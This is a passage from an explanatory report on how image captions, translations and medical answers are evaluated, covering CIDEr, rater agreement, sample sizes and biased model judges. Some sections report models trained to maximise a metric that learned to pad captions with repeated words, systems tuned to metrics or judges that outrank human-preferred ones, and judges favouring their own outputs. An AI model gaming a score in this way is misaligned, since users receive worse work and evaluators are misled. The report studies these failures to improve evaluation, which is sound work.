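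COCO uses a variant called CIDEr-D, which runs from 0 to 10, where 10 is a perfect match with every reference. The human score of 0.854 is less than a tenth of that, so people's captions of the same photograph share little distinctive wording, and a model has a lot of room to score higher.

Fang and colleagues also asked people to compare the system's captions with human ones, using other COCO images. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The system's caption was better in 7.8% of cases and equally good in 26.2%, so it matched or beat the human caption 34% of the time.

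The competition that COCO's organizers held in 2015 had a similar result. People came sixth by CIDEr and thirteenth of 16 by BLEU-4, but human judges put them far ahead. The judges considered a person's caption at least as good as another person's in 63.8% of cases, and the best system's caption at least as good as a person's in 27.3%.

### Training for the score

The claims then moved to a harder benchmark, *nocaps* (2018), which has 15,100 images with 166,100 human captions. Many of the images show objects that are rare or absent in COCO's captions. The first models scored well below people, but *VIVO* (2020) reported an overall CIDEr score above the human one. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) says the model beat people on images that contain familiar objects, alone or mixed with new ones. For images with only new objects, the review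 says only that the model beat the other models.

The best version of this model was trained with self-critical sequence training, a form of reinforcement learning that can reward a model directly for its score on a metric, usually CIDEr-D. The people who wrote the references had no such incentive, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

Training of this kind can produce nonsense, as dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, found with Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram. These average 38 words, compared with about 10 for COCO, and each image has only one. CIDEr-D multiplies the similarity to each reference by a length penalty,

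$$e^{-d^2/72}$$

where $d$ is the difference in the number of words. A caption that is 10 words too short keeps only 25% of its score, whether the reference has 15 words or 100. A model trained to raise CIDEr-D learned to fill the space by repeating itself. It described one aerial photograph with the word for "aerial" three times in a row, followed by a long string of "houses". The same training works much better on COCO, where the captions are short and similar in length, so padding probably doesn't explain the high scores there.

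### Scoring captions by hand

By 2021, the human captions ranked 250th on COCO's leaderboard. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) checked this ranking with a scoring guide called THumB. Raters give a caption 1 to 5 points for precision (how accurate it is) and 1 to 5 for recall (how much of the important content it covers). The total is the average of the two, minus small penalties for problems such as bad grammar, wordiness or comments about someone's looks. Four of the researchers scored one human caption and four machine captions for each of 500 images, without knowing which was which.

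The table shows results for people, the best model and the weakest model. CIDEr scores use the same scale as before, multiplied by 100.

| | Precision | Recall | THumB total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

The best model's CIDEr score is 30 points higher than that of the human captions. The weakest model scores on par with them, although its THumB total is 0.68 points lower. CIDEr ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did and misplaced only the human captions.

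One photograph shows a broken fire hydrant. A model wrote "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", which got full marks for precision, 3 for recall, and a CIDEr score of 205. A human wrote that the hydrant was "spewing water all over a street creating a rainbow", which got full marks for precision and recall but a CIDEr score of 121. The rainbow is probably the reason someone took the picture, but mentioning it adds little to a caption's CIDEr score if most of the references don't mention it.

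Models also described things as more ordinary than they were. For a photograph of someone wearing a tie but no shirt, three of the four models mentioned a shirt. That is a sensible guess about people in ties, but it misses what is unusual about the picture.

The human captions scored higher on precision as well as recall, so they would still come out ahead for someone who only needs a short label and might care less about recall than Kasai and colleagues do. A more serious concern is that the raters were the researchers who wrote the scoring guide, and they may sometimes have recognized a human caption by its style.

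### Do people prefer model captions now?

For long descriptions, people now seem to like the best models' captions about as much as human ones. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 votes on detailed descriptions of everyday photographs written by 14 models and by people. The human descriptions came from a dataset whose writers had to be thorough and accurate. The judges, all graduate students in language processing, spent an average of 142 seconds choosing the better of two unlabeled descriptions. They were told to penalize invented objects heavily and not to favor length. When two judges saw the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time.

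GPT-4o did at least as well as the human writers, while most models with public weights did clearly worse. The researchers describe the top models as comparable to people, so this is closer to parity than to a large lead. Thoroughness probably explains GPT-4o's score better than length does, because its descriptions were closer in length to the human ones than any other model's. For a photograph of a yacht, for example, it mentioned the pictures in the windows of a building behind the yacht, which the human writer had left out. Models still made some odd mistakes. They misread clocks, and one said a gray cat had its paw raised when the paw belonged to another cat.

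CIDEr doesn't work for this kind of caption. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of −0.28 with the judges' ranking, so it tended slightly to favor the models the judges ranked lower. Each image had only one reference, and the descriptions were long and varied in length. Dos Santos and colleagues found that CIDEr-D fails under these conditions.

Two papers report larger wins for models, but they are weaker evidence about human writing. For *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset of captioned images, people compared captions for 5,000 images and ranked long ones by Gemini and InternVL3 above the originals. The original captions were shorter and may not have been written to describe the images. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fairly small model beat expert human descriptions, but GPT-4.1 was the judge. The "human" descriptions were also partly machine-written,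 since a language model had turned three people's spoken descriptions of each image into one text.

*RubiCap* also replaces the human consensus with a consensus of models during training. Five models describe each image, and a detail counts as accurate only if at least three of them mention it. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then writes a checklist of what the model being trained missed, and that model gets a reward for each item it gets right. This protects against details that a single model makes up, but if only one of the five mentions the rainbow, the checklist will leave it out.

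People still tend to prefer human captions when the captions are a single sentence. In the study by Madinei and colleagues, 46 participants made 10,670 choices between captions. The human caption was always the one most similar to the other human captions of that image, and the model's caption had to be about as long, because judges tend to prefer longer texts. From these choices, the researchers estimate that people would pick a caption by Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, over the human one 40.4% of the time.

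Part of the model's deficit comes from describing people who aren't there. Across 22 open models, 48.8% of captions for images without people mentioned a person, about four times the human rate. Typically, the image showed objects such as tableware or tools, and the model described somebody doing something with them. When only the model's caption mentioned a person who wasn't there, the odds that a participant chose it fell by about two-thirds. Extra training to reduce these errors raised Qwen3.5-9B's estimated win rate to 43.7%.

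The same formula gives 43.0% for human captions other than the consensus one, so the retrained model seems to write captions as well as an ordinary person. This evidence is weak because no participant compared two human captions, and the formula depends on little besides whether the captions mention people.

### The same effect in medical answers

Automatic scores can also put a model above experts in fields where mistakes matter more. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) used patients' questions about wounds, each with photographs and answers from three medical experts. They scored one expert's answer against the other two, and GPT-4o's answer against all three. Medical experts also judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

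| | English: held-out expert | English: GPT-4o | Chinese: held-out expert | Chinese: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

GPT-4o won on every automatic score but clearly lost with the human experts. Some of its wins mean little, because the BERTScore differences are tiny, the extra reference gave GPT-4o's answers one more text to match, and the model judge was scoring its own answers. The two human figures also aren't quite the same measure, because the figure for the held-out answers is the share that another expert found acceptable.

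The Chinese result is more worrying. There, the rater scored GPT-4o's answers for factual consistency with the experts' answers, not for overall quality. A comparison with references should capture this kind of agreement, yet GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score was more than twice the held-out expert's. GPT-4o's answers apparently shared more wording with the experts' answers but less of the medical content.

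## Can raters still order outputs that are all good?

Human judges exposed the misleading captioning scores, and their ratings are also the final standard in translation and summarization. That standard only works if judges can tell two good texts apart. In the Czech experiment with "optimal" translations, raters agreed much less about the best translation than about the worst, which is a reason to doubt that they can.

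### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is how often two raters give the same verdict. In the main Reddit evaluations by Stiennon and colleagues, two labelers picked the same summary about 73% of the time.

Researchers can also ask one person to do the same task twice. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then did it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), by contrast, annotators who scored the main sections of 50 research papers twice ranked them almost the same way both times. A language model repeated its scores even more closely, but that doesn't mean they were right.

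Raters who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the Reddit labelers chose each side equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and their kappa is $(0.73-0.5)/0.5=0.46$. On a common scale that *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites, this is "moderate", and anything up to 0.20 is "slight". Krippendorff's *alpha* is a similar measure that works for any number of raters.

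Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a conclusion. For *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native Persian speakers labeled models' answers about idioms as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0% of the answers from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, the stronger model. The researchers took this as a sign that stronger models are harder to judge. But kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1, which suggests the opposite. These figures imply that the raters would have agreed on about 86% of Qwen's answers by chance, presumably because most of them got the same label.

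### Why careful raters agree less about good texts

A rater's score is partly the text's true quality and partly error. If $T$ is the variance of true quality across the texts and $E$ the variance of the errors, the *reliability* of the scores is

$$\frac{T}{T+E}$$

This is also the expected correlation between two raters whose errors are independent. Suppose $E$ is 1. In a mixed collection of good and bad translations, $T$ might be 4, so reliability is $4/5=0.8$. If the bad systems improve until $T$ is 0.25, reliability falls to $0.25/1.25=0.2$, even though the raters are as careful as before. If quality and errors follow bell curves, two raters would pick the same translation from a random pair 80% of the time in the first collection and 56% in the second.

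The formula depends on how much the texts differ, not on how good they are. Raters would agree just as little about texts that are all equally bad. That may be part of what happened with WMT's Maasai translations in 2025, nearly all of which scored below 10.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, because the raters and the task stayed the same. Five experts read long answers to research questions in computer science and ranked them three at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best of six systems, and 73.1% when comparing the best with the worst. If each pair of systems came up equally often, both figures rest on only about 40 comparisons, so some of the gap could be chance.

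The Reddit data show a similar pattern. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when they compared a reference with an imitation model's summary, but about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same preference-trained model.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports even lower agreement. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by an older or simpler related model. They chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. Their average alpha was 0.07, and their overall choices matched 51.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

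An earlier study scored stories on the same five qualities, but its stories, written by Reddit users and weaker models from 2023, varied much more in quality. Five readers' averaged judgments had a reliability of 0.60 in that study and about 0.27 in the new one. Averaging over five readers divides the error variance by five, so these figures imply single-reader reliabilities of 0.23 and 0.07. If readers' errors were equally large in both studies, the variance in true quality was about a quarter as large in the new study. This estimate is rough because the new readers chose between stories instead of scoring them.

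*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed 10,461 comparisons of answers by six language models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd's in 48% of cases when the two models were close in overall quality and in 51% when they were far apart, whereas the formula predicts less disagreement when the gap is wider. The mismatch may arise because Jha grouped the comparisons by the models' average quality. A strong and a weak model may answer an easy question equally well, so a large gap between models doesn't guarantee a large gap between two particular answers.

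### How many comparisons a small lead needs

Low agreement on single texts doesn't prevent researchers from ranking systems, because errors average out over many texts. But small leads need very many comparisons. If a system's true win rate is $0.5+d$, the usual 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the lead when the number of comparisons reaches

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5}{d}\right)^2$$

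Telling a 60% preference from a coin toss takes about 96 comparisons, while a 52% preference takes about 2,400. Even with that many, researchers would detect the preference only about half the time. They need about twice as many comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it.

*How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) had people rank news summaries by three quite different models and found that 50 articles were enough to identify the better of two. That is plenty for comparing GPT-4 with FlanT5, since GPT-4 won 79% of the time on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. But StableLM beat FlanT5 by only 54% to 46% on 100 articles, which could easily be chance. The study drew its smaller samples from the same 100 articles, so it couldn't show whether a new set of articles would give the same winner.

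The calculation also assumes that every judgment is independent, which is rarely true. In the short-story study, GPT-5 won 60% of 140 judgments against GPT-4o. If the judgments were independent, the range would be 52% to 68%, and the lead would be significant. But they came from only seven readers and 20 pairs of stories. When the researchers allowed for differences between readers and between pairs, the range widened to 43% to 78%, which includes 50%.

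Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They drew simulated evaluations from real ratings of toxic comments and compared a model that matched the raters with one that had random errors added. On several measures, 500 ratings seemed enough to separate the models when they ignored the fact that the same people had rated whole batches of comments, but 2,500 were needed when they took it into account.

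### Whether rankings repeat with new raters

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three professional translators mark errors in every translation of 181 documents from WMT 2022. The work covered 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese entries and produced almost 140,000 ratings. The table shows how similarly two raters ranked the entries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

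| Ranking based on | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| A single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All documents both raters judged | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Two professionals who disagree about most single documents can still produce similar overall rankings. When they judge only a sentence or two, they can show almost no agreement. For WMT's Chinese–English translations from 2022, *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.29 between one pair of MQM raters. For five other pairs, each with at least 280 segments in common, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.13.

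Riley and colleagues then drew many simulated studies from their data and checked whether every significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another. They wanted a strict test because most measures of similarity depend heavily on pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. Hardly any pair of studies passed an even stricter version, which also required each difference to be significant in the second study.

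Comparing experts with crowd workers is a harder test than comparing raters of the same kind. Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order because most of the opposite verdicts canceled out.

The identical rankings were partly luck. Changing the raters typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of the six would have changed places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance is 86%, and with 20 a change is almost certain. WMT's rankings often have more than 15 entries, so a human reference's exact place among close competitors probably depends on who the raters were.

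### Mistakes, missing knowledge and taste

Raters can disagree for different reasons. Suppose two people compare translations of the French sentence about the council vote. One may skim and overlook "Thursday" (noise), or may not know that *mardi* means Tuesday (missing expertise). Or both may see that two translations are correct, but one prefers the formal "The council postponed the vote" and the other prefers "Councillors have pushed the vote back" (taste).

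Raters who disagree because of noise will often disagree with their own earlier verdicts too, so repeating the task can reveal the noise. Missing knowledge usually shows up when raters explain their choices to each other. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that one of them had often overlooked or misunderstood something, though they may also have given in to each other. A difference of taste should remain even after raters repeat the task and discuss their choices.

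Hwang and colleagues showed experts where a model's verdict on the relevance of a passage differed from their own. The experts could keep their verdict, accept the model's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own in only about 15% to 17% of cases. On questions near their field, they often accepted the model's verdict. On questions they had written themselves, about topics they knew very well, they more often called the difference subjective, so greater expertise didn't bring them closer to a single right answer.

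The short-story study provides good evidence that readers' tastes differed. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. If all seven readers had the same preferences and differed only by chance, their rates should mostly fall within 13 points of the 55% average. The readers also weren't choosing at random, since all seven agreed on three of the pairs.

The researchers' other argument is weaker. For six of the seven readers, overall choices closely matched choices on at least one of the five qualities, which the researchers see as a sign of stable personal standards. But the readers made all six choices about a pair together, so someone who picked a story on a whim and then favored it on the other questions would look just as consistent. A second round some weeks later would have shown whether the choices reflected whims or stable standards.

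### When raters agree and are wrong

Raters can also agree because they share a bias. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August et al., 2021) measured accuracy separately from agreement by using a task with a known right answer. Each of 780 crowd workers read five passages, from stories, news articles or recipes, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3. Their agreement (alpha) on the GPT-3 task was close to 0.

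The workers mostly relied on the wrong features of the text. In a sample of their explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Some workers took a feature as a sign of human writing while others took the same feature as a sign of a machine. Workers chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine in about half of all verdicts, even when the machine text came from GPT-3.

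The researchers then tried three kinds of short training with new workers. Practice on three examples with explained answers helped most, but accuracy only reached 55%. Half of the reasons workers gave now concerned content, and the share of "definite" verdicts rose to about 65%, so confidence grew faster than accuracy. Agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy. Workers who read extra instructions and then judged stories had the highest alpha, 0.11, but were right only half the time. Those who practiced on examples had a lower alpha for stories, 0.06, but were right 57% of the time.

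Guessing who wrote a text is different from judging its quality, and better-paid raters would probably do better. But the tendency to focus on form matters for quality judgments too. Raters can check grammar quickly, but they can only spot a false claim in a summary by going back to the source.

The reliability formula can show what a shared bias does. Suppose all raters like longer texts, length is unrelated to quality, and this preference adds 0.75 to the variance of each rater's scores. The variances of true quality and error are still 0.25 and 1.

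| Correlation | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Between two raters | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Between one rater and true quality | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Between the average of very many raters and true quality | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The bias makes raters agree more while their scores become less accurate. Extra raters can't fix this, because they all make the same error.

Length is usually related to quality. In OpenAI's work on summaries, differences in length explained about a third of the larger preference-trained model's lead over the imitation model of the same size. OpenAI told its labelers to consider how much important information a summary covered, so a preference for longer summaries was partly legitimate, and adjusting for length removes that legitimate part too.

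A confident tone could mislead raters in a similar way. A rater who can't read the French may trust a translation that gives the day as "Thursday" over one that adds a note of doubt.

### Which remedies work

Experts help when the disagreement comes from missing knowledge, as they did when Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate WMT's translations. A second expert can help too. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a second expert revised the error marks that experts had made in an earlier round, which improved their quality. Critiques written by a model can also point out flaws that a reader has missed. But expertise doesn't remove differences of taste. In Jha's data, the two experts on an item disagreed half the time.

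Having one rater judge all the outputs for a source cancels differences in strictness. If a strict rater gives every translation 10 points less than a lenient one, a system whose outputs mostly go to the strict rater looks worse than it is. If the strict rater judges every system's translation of a document, all the systems lose the same 10 points. In Riley and colleagues' English–German simulations, using the same rater for every system about doubled the chance that a second study would produce the same ranking as the first. The rater doesn't need to see the outputs together, although raters agreed slightly more when Zouhar and colleagues put three translations on one screen.

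Extra ratings per item reduce noise. When OpenAI took the majority vote of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. However, the company usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more of them. To see why this can be sensible, suppose $N$ ratings are spread evenly over $n$ texts and $R$ raters. The uncertainty (variance) of the measured gap between two systems is then roughly

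$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{taste}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}$$

The three variances describe how much the gap changes from text to text, how much raters differ in which system they favor, and how much random error a single rating has. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, rating 500 texts twice instead of 1,000 texts once doubles the first term and leaves the others unchanged. This matches Riley and colleagues' simulations, in which rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

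The middle term shrinks only when more annotators take part. At WMT 2025, for example, extra texts couldn't have made up for having a single English–Czech annotator.

Pandita and colleagues recommend more ratings per item, which seems to contradict this. But they studied judgments of safety and offensiveness, and some of their measures compare a model with the whole range of people's answers. For chatbot conversations, those measures often worked best with 100 ratings per conversation. Researchers need many people to judge the same text if they want to know how opinion divides, but can spend the budget on more texts if they only need an average.

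When raters disagree because their tastes differ, the average may not reflect any one rater's preferences. Suppose ten readers each compare 100 pairs of stories, and system A wins half of the 1,000 comparisons. All ten readers may have chosen A about half the time, which would mean the systems are evenly matched. Or five readers may have chosen A 90 times each and the other five only 10 times each, which would mean the two groups have strong but opposite preferences. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting a win rate for every reader, as the short-story study does. To do so, they need a record of who gave each rating, which Jha found had been discarded in one of four well-known preference datasets.

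Some apparent differences of taste may arise because raters imagine different uses for a text. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, people preferred GPT-4's summaries to StableLM's 79% of the time when asked simply which was better. When asked which summary best captured the main details, a clear majority chose StableLM's. Instructions that specify what a text is for, like those WMT attached to its 2026 texts, can settle such disagreements before rating begins.

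## Can automatic judges rank outputs that are all good?

People may need thousands of comparisons to separate two good systems. A program could make those comparisons instead, but that only helps if it can still tell good outputs apart. Kanojia and colleagues learned how well automatic metrics do this in 2026, when they used them to choose their pseudo-references for WMT.

### Letting metrics choose the references

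Seven models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five smaller models with public weights) translated 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs. Most translated each document several times with different prompts, so 26 combinations of model and prompt produced about 80,000 candidate translations. Three reference-free metrics (MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET) scored every candidate. A program kept one candidate per document, at first the one with the best average of its MetricX and CometKiwi ranks.

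A language checker then flagged 154 of the 3,277 selections as the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the checker mistook Indonesian for Malay, but the other 145 were in the wrong language even though the instructions had named the right one. Of the 198 selections for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 for Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. For one transcript of old film dialogue, a fluent Russian translation scored higher than the Kazakh one on all three metrics.

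The researchers also tried picking whichever of the top three candidates was most similar to the other two. This still left 87 selections in the wrong language, because two Russian translations support each other. What worked was a penalty. If $x$ is a candidate's MetricX score (an estimate of error, so lower is better), and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for that document's candidates, the new score was

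$$\frac{\mu-x}{\sigma}-3p$$

where $p$ is the checker's confidence that the candidate is in the wrong language, or 0 if the language is right. The Russian film dialogue dropped from 0.82 to −2.18, and a Kazakh version with 0.71 won. With the penalty, no selection was in the wrong language.

Choosing between good translations in the right language was harder. To see which metric to trust, the researchers took the translation that people had rated best for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT 2025. Across these translations, the correlation with the human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Correlations always drop when the texts differ little in quality, but MetricX's stayed much higher than the other two. When the metrics were used to pick the better of two translations of the same passage, their choices matched people's in only 56% to 58% of cases, compared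 with 50% for guessing. The final program therefore relied on MetricX and used xCOMET mainly to break near-ties.

Human raters later scored both the selections and a separate entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ESA's scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the two on the same segments.

| Source of the selected translation | Segments | Pseudo-references | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
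| One of the five smaller models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

Gemini scored about the same on both sets, so the texts in the second row were no harder. For those texts, the program had chosen a smaller model's translations, mostly because MetricX scored them best, but people thought they were far worse than Gemini's. Using Gemini's entry for every text would have scored about 7 points higher overall than choosing by the metrics.

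Even so, the pseudo-references were about as useful for ranking systems as human references. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, to score 30 systems on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch. The resulting ranking had a $\tau$ of 0.83 with the human ranking when chrF used the pseudo-references and 0.82 when it used the human references. A $\tau$ of 0.83 means that roughly 37 of the 435 pairs of systems were in the wrong order.

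This is a good result for a method that needs no translators, but it comes from one metric and from the six language pairs that had human translations, which didn't include Kazakh or Belarusian. The systems in WMT also range from the strongest commercial models to very small ones, which makes many pairs of systems easy to rank. The ranking was less reliable among the top systems. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score but came eighth with human raters, and it had written 23% of the pseudo-references.

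### Metrics with a corrupted reference

Metrics that take a reference have a related weakness. For REBEAL, Kim and colleagues damaged human post-edited references in seven ways, including swapping names as described earlier, adding typos, reversing a "not" and replacing the text with a translation into a third language. For each kind of damage, they checked how often it raised an output's score and how many of the 36 pairs in the ranking of nine systems changed order.

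Swapped names and wrong languages did the most damage to the rankings. The other five types reversed at most two pairs.

| Metric | Higher score with swapped names | Higher score with wrong language | Pairs reversed by swapped names | Pairs reversed by wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 0% | 6–8 | 0–1 |
| BERTScore | 95% | 0% | 5–7 | 0–1 |
| xCOMET | 27% | 12% | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| MetricX-24 | 23% | 14% | 1–3 | 3–4 |

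Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name. Replacing Vicente Siso with Picasso in the reference leaves it sharing fewer characters with an output that correctly names Siso, so the chrF score should fall, but it rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. It rose most when the fewest names had changed. The most likely explanation is that the references with swapped names were otherwise worded much more like the outputs than the clean references were. That would account for most of the change in chrF and BERTScore. It would also mean that xCOMET and MetricX are more sensitive to names than the table suggests, since they gave lower scores on average despite the closer wording.

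The wrong-language result is easier to believe. MetricX's score got worse by only 0.8 points on its 25-point scale when the reference was in an unrelated language, but by 7.1 when the reference was a neighboring sentence from the same document. The score seems to depend much more on meaning than on language, which probably also explains how Russian translations were selected for the Kazakh references.

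The researchers also examined errors that occurred naturally in the references. WMT's 2024 English–German set has two human references, so they scored the second against the first on 288 segments where raters had found no errors in the second. The second reference's average xCOMET score was 0.961 where the first was also error-free and 0.910 where the first had errors. But its average CometKiwi score, which did not use the first reference, also dropped, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with faulty references were apparently just harder to score, so this test gives little evidence that the faults themselves lowered xCOMET's scores.

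### Systems tuned to the metric

Developers can use a metric to improve a system as well as to grade it. The system can generate many translations and keep the one that the metric scores highest, or training can reward the system for high scores. Both methods favor translations that the metric overrates as well as those it correctly scores highly.

Suppose a system writes 26 translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be about 2 standard deviations above average, however accurate the metric is. Its true quality will be only about $2r$ standard deviations above average, where $r$ is the correlation between the metric and true quality. The real gain is therefore half the gain in score when $r$ is 0.5, and about a fourteenth when $r$ is 0.07.

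Training on a metric can do more harm than this, because a system can learn to produce whatever the metric overrates. Kanojia and colleagues point out that the developers of their candidate models may have tuned them to the same kinds of metrics that were used to choose among them. This might explain why MetricX rated translations from some of the smaller models above those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, although people thought the smaller models' translations were much worse.

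WMT's results show the same mismatch. In 2024, Unbabel's Tower-70B, which used metrics to choose among its own candidates, led the automatic ranking, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with human raters. In 2025, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that its automatic scores may favor systems that use metrics to pick their output.

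The tuned systems weren't bad. Human raters ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT second for English–Russian, for example. But an automatic score can't show how much of a system's lead is real.

Developers now also tune their systems to model judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that asks a language model to translate a text, then to translate it again and do better. A model judge chooses among the candidates by comparing them in pairs, with instructions to ignore their order and length. Human raters placed this system among the six strongest participants, so choosing with a judge doesn't necessarily lead to poor translations, though we can't tell from the ranking how much the judge helped. According to *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's team wanted an automatic judge partly to guide the development of its translation models, and then used that judge as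 the main measure of their quality.

### What model judges favor

A model judge can also have preferences that nobody has deliberately exploited. FACET, the judge that Kim and colleagues built on GPT-4.1 mini, ranked up to 31 entries in each language pair of WMT 2026. Post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3, below eleven of the machine systems. But human translations from scratch came first in the human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analyzed.

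The two rankings mostly cover different language pairs, since FACET also scored human translations into languages such as Ligurian and Northern Sami. But they also disagree on the pairs they share. FACET placed the human translations from scratch 15th for Czech–German, 8th for English–Icelandic and 9th for English–Estonian. A developer who trusted FACET would have concluded that many systems had surpassed the translators. A stronger model might make a better judge, but this one was wrong about how systems compare with human translators, which is the comparison a super-reference result depends on.

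*Self-preference is* the tendency of a model judge to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by other models. The training that led a model to produce a phrasing may also lead it to rate that phrasing as natural. If the same training causes its mistakes, including poor word choice and the wrong level of formality, the model is also unlikely to detect them when judging.

*Hy-MT3* contains a possible case. Tencent's judge uses two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a version of Qwen. The team used it to evaluate many translation systems, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, and also had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B score the same translations. The table gives the averages over four benchmarks for models that reason before they answer.

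| Model | Tencent's judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.5 | 82.6 |

DeepSeek's model leads by 2 points when it is one of the judges and comes fourth when it isn't. This looks like self-preference, but the two judges also had different prompts. When DeepSeek's model translated without reasoning first, it came fifth with Tencent's judge and sixth with OpenAI's model, so the judge doesn't favor everything it writes. Only human ratings of the same translations could show whether the 2-point lead is deserved.

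The pseudo-references probably favored GPT-5.5 in a similar way, because it had written some of them. Kanojia and colleagues limited this by taking no more than a quarter of their references from any one model. They also recorded where each reference came from, so other researchers can leave out a model's own texts when scoring that model.

### How much labeling a judge can save

A biased judge can still be useful if researchers measure its bias. They can have people check a small sample of outputs, see how far the judge was off, and correct its average on the rest. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 translations. If people check 500 of these and accept 10 percentage points more than the judge did, the corrected estimate is 90%.

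In symbols, $s$ is a person's verdict on an output (1 for good, 0 for bad) and $\tilde s$ is the judge's. With $N$ outputs that only the judge has seen and $n$ that both have seen, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because it rests on the small sample. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, and researchers give the judge the best possible weight, even an unlimited supply of judge verdicts only makes $n$ human labels as informative as

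$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels would be alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this is at most $2n$. So however many outputs the judge scores, it can't cut the number of human labels by more than half.

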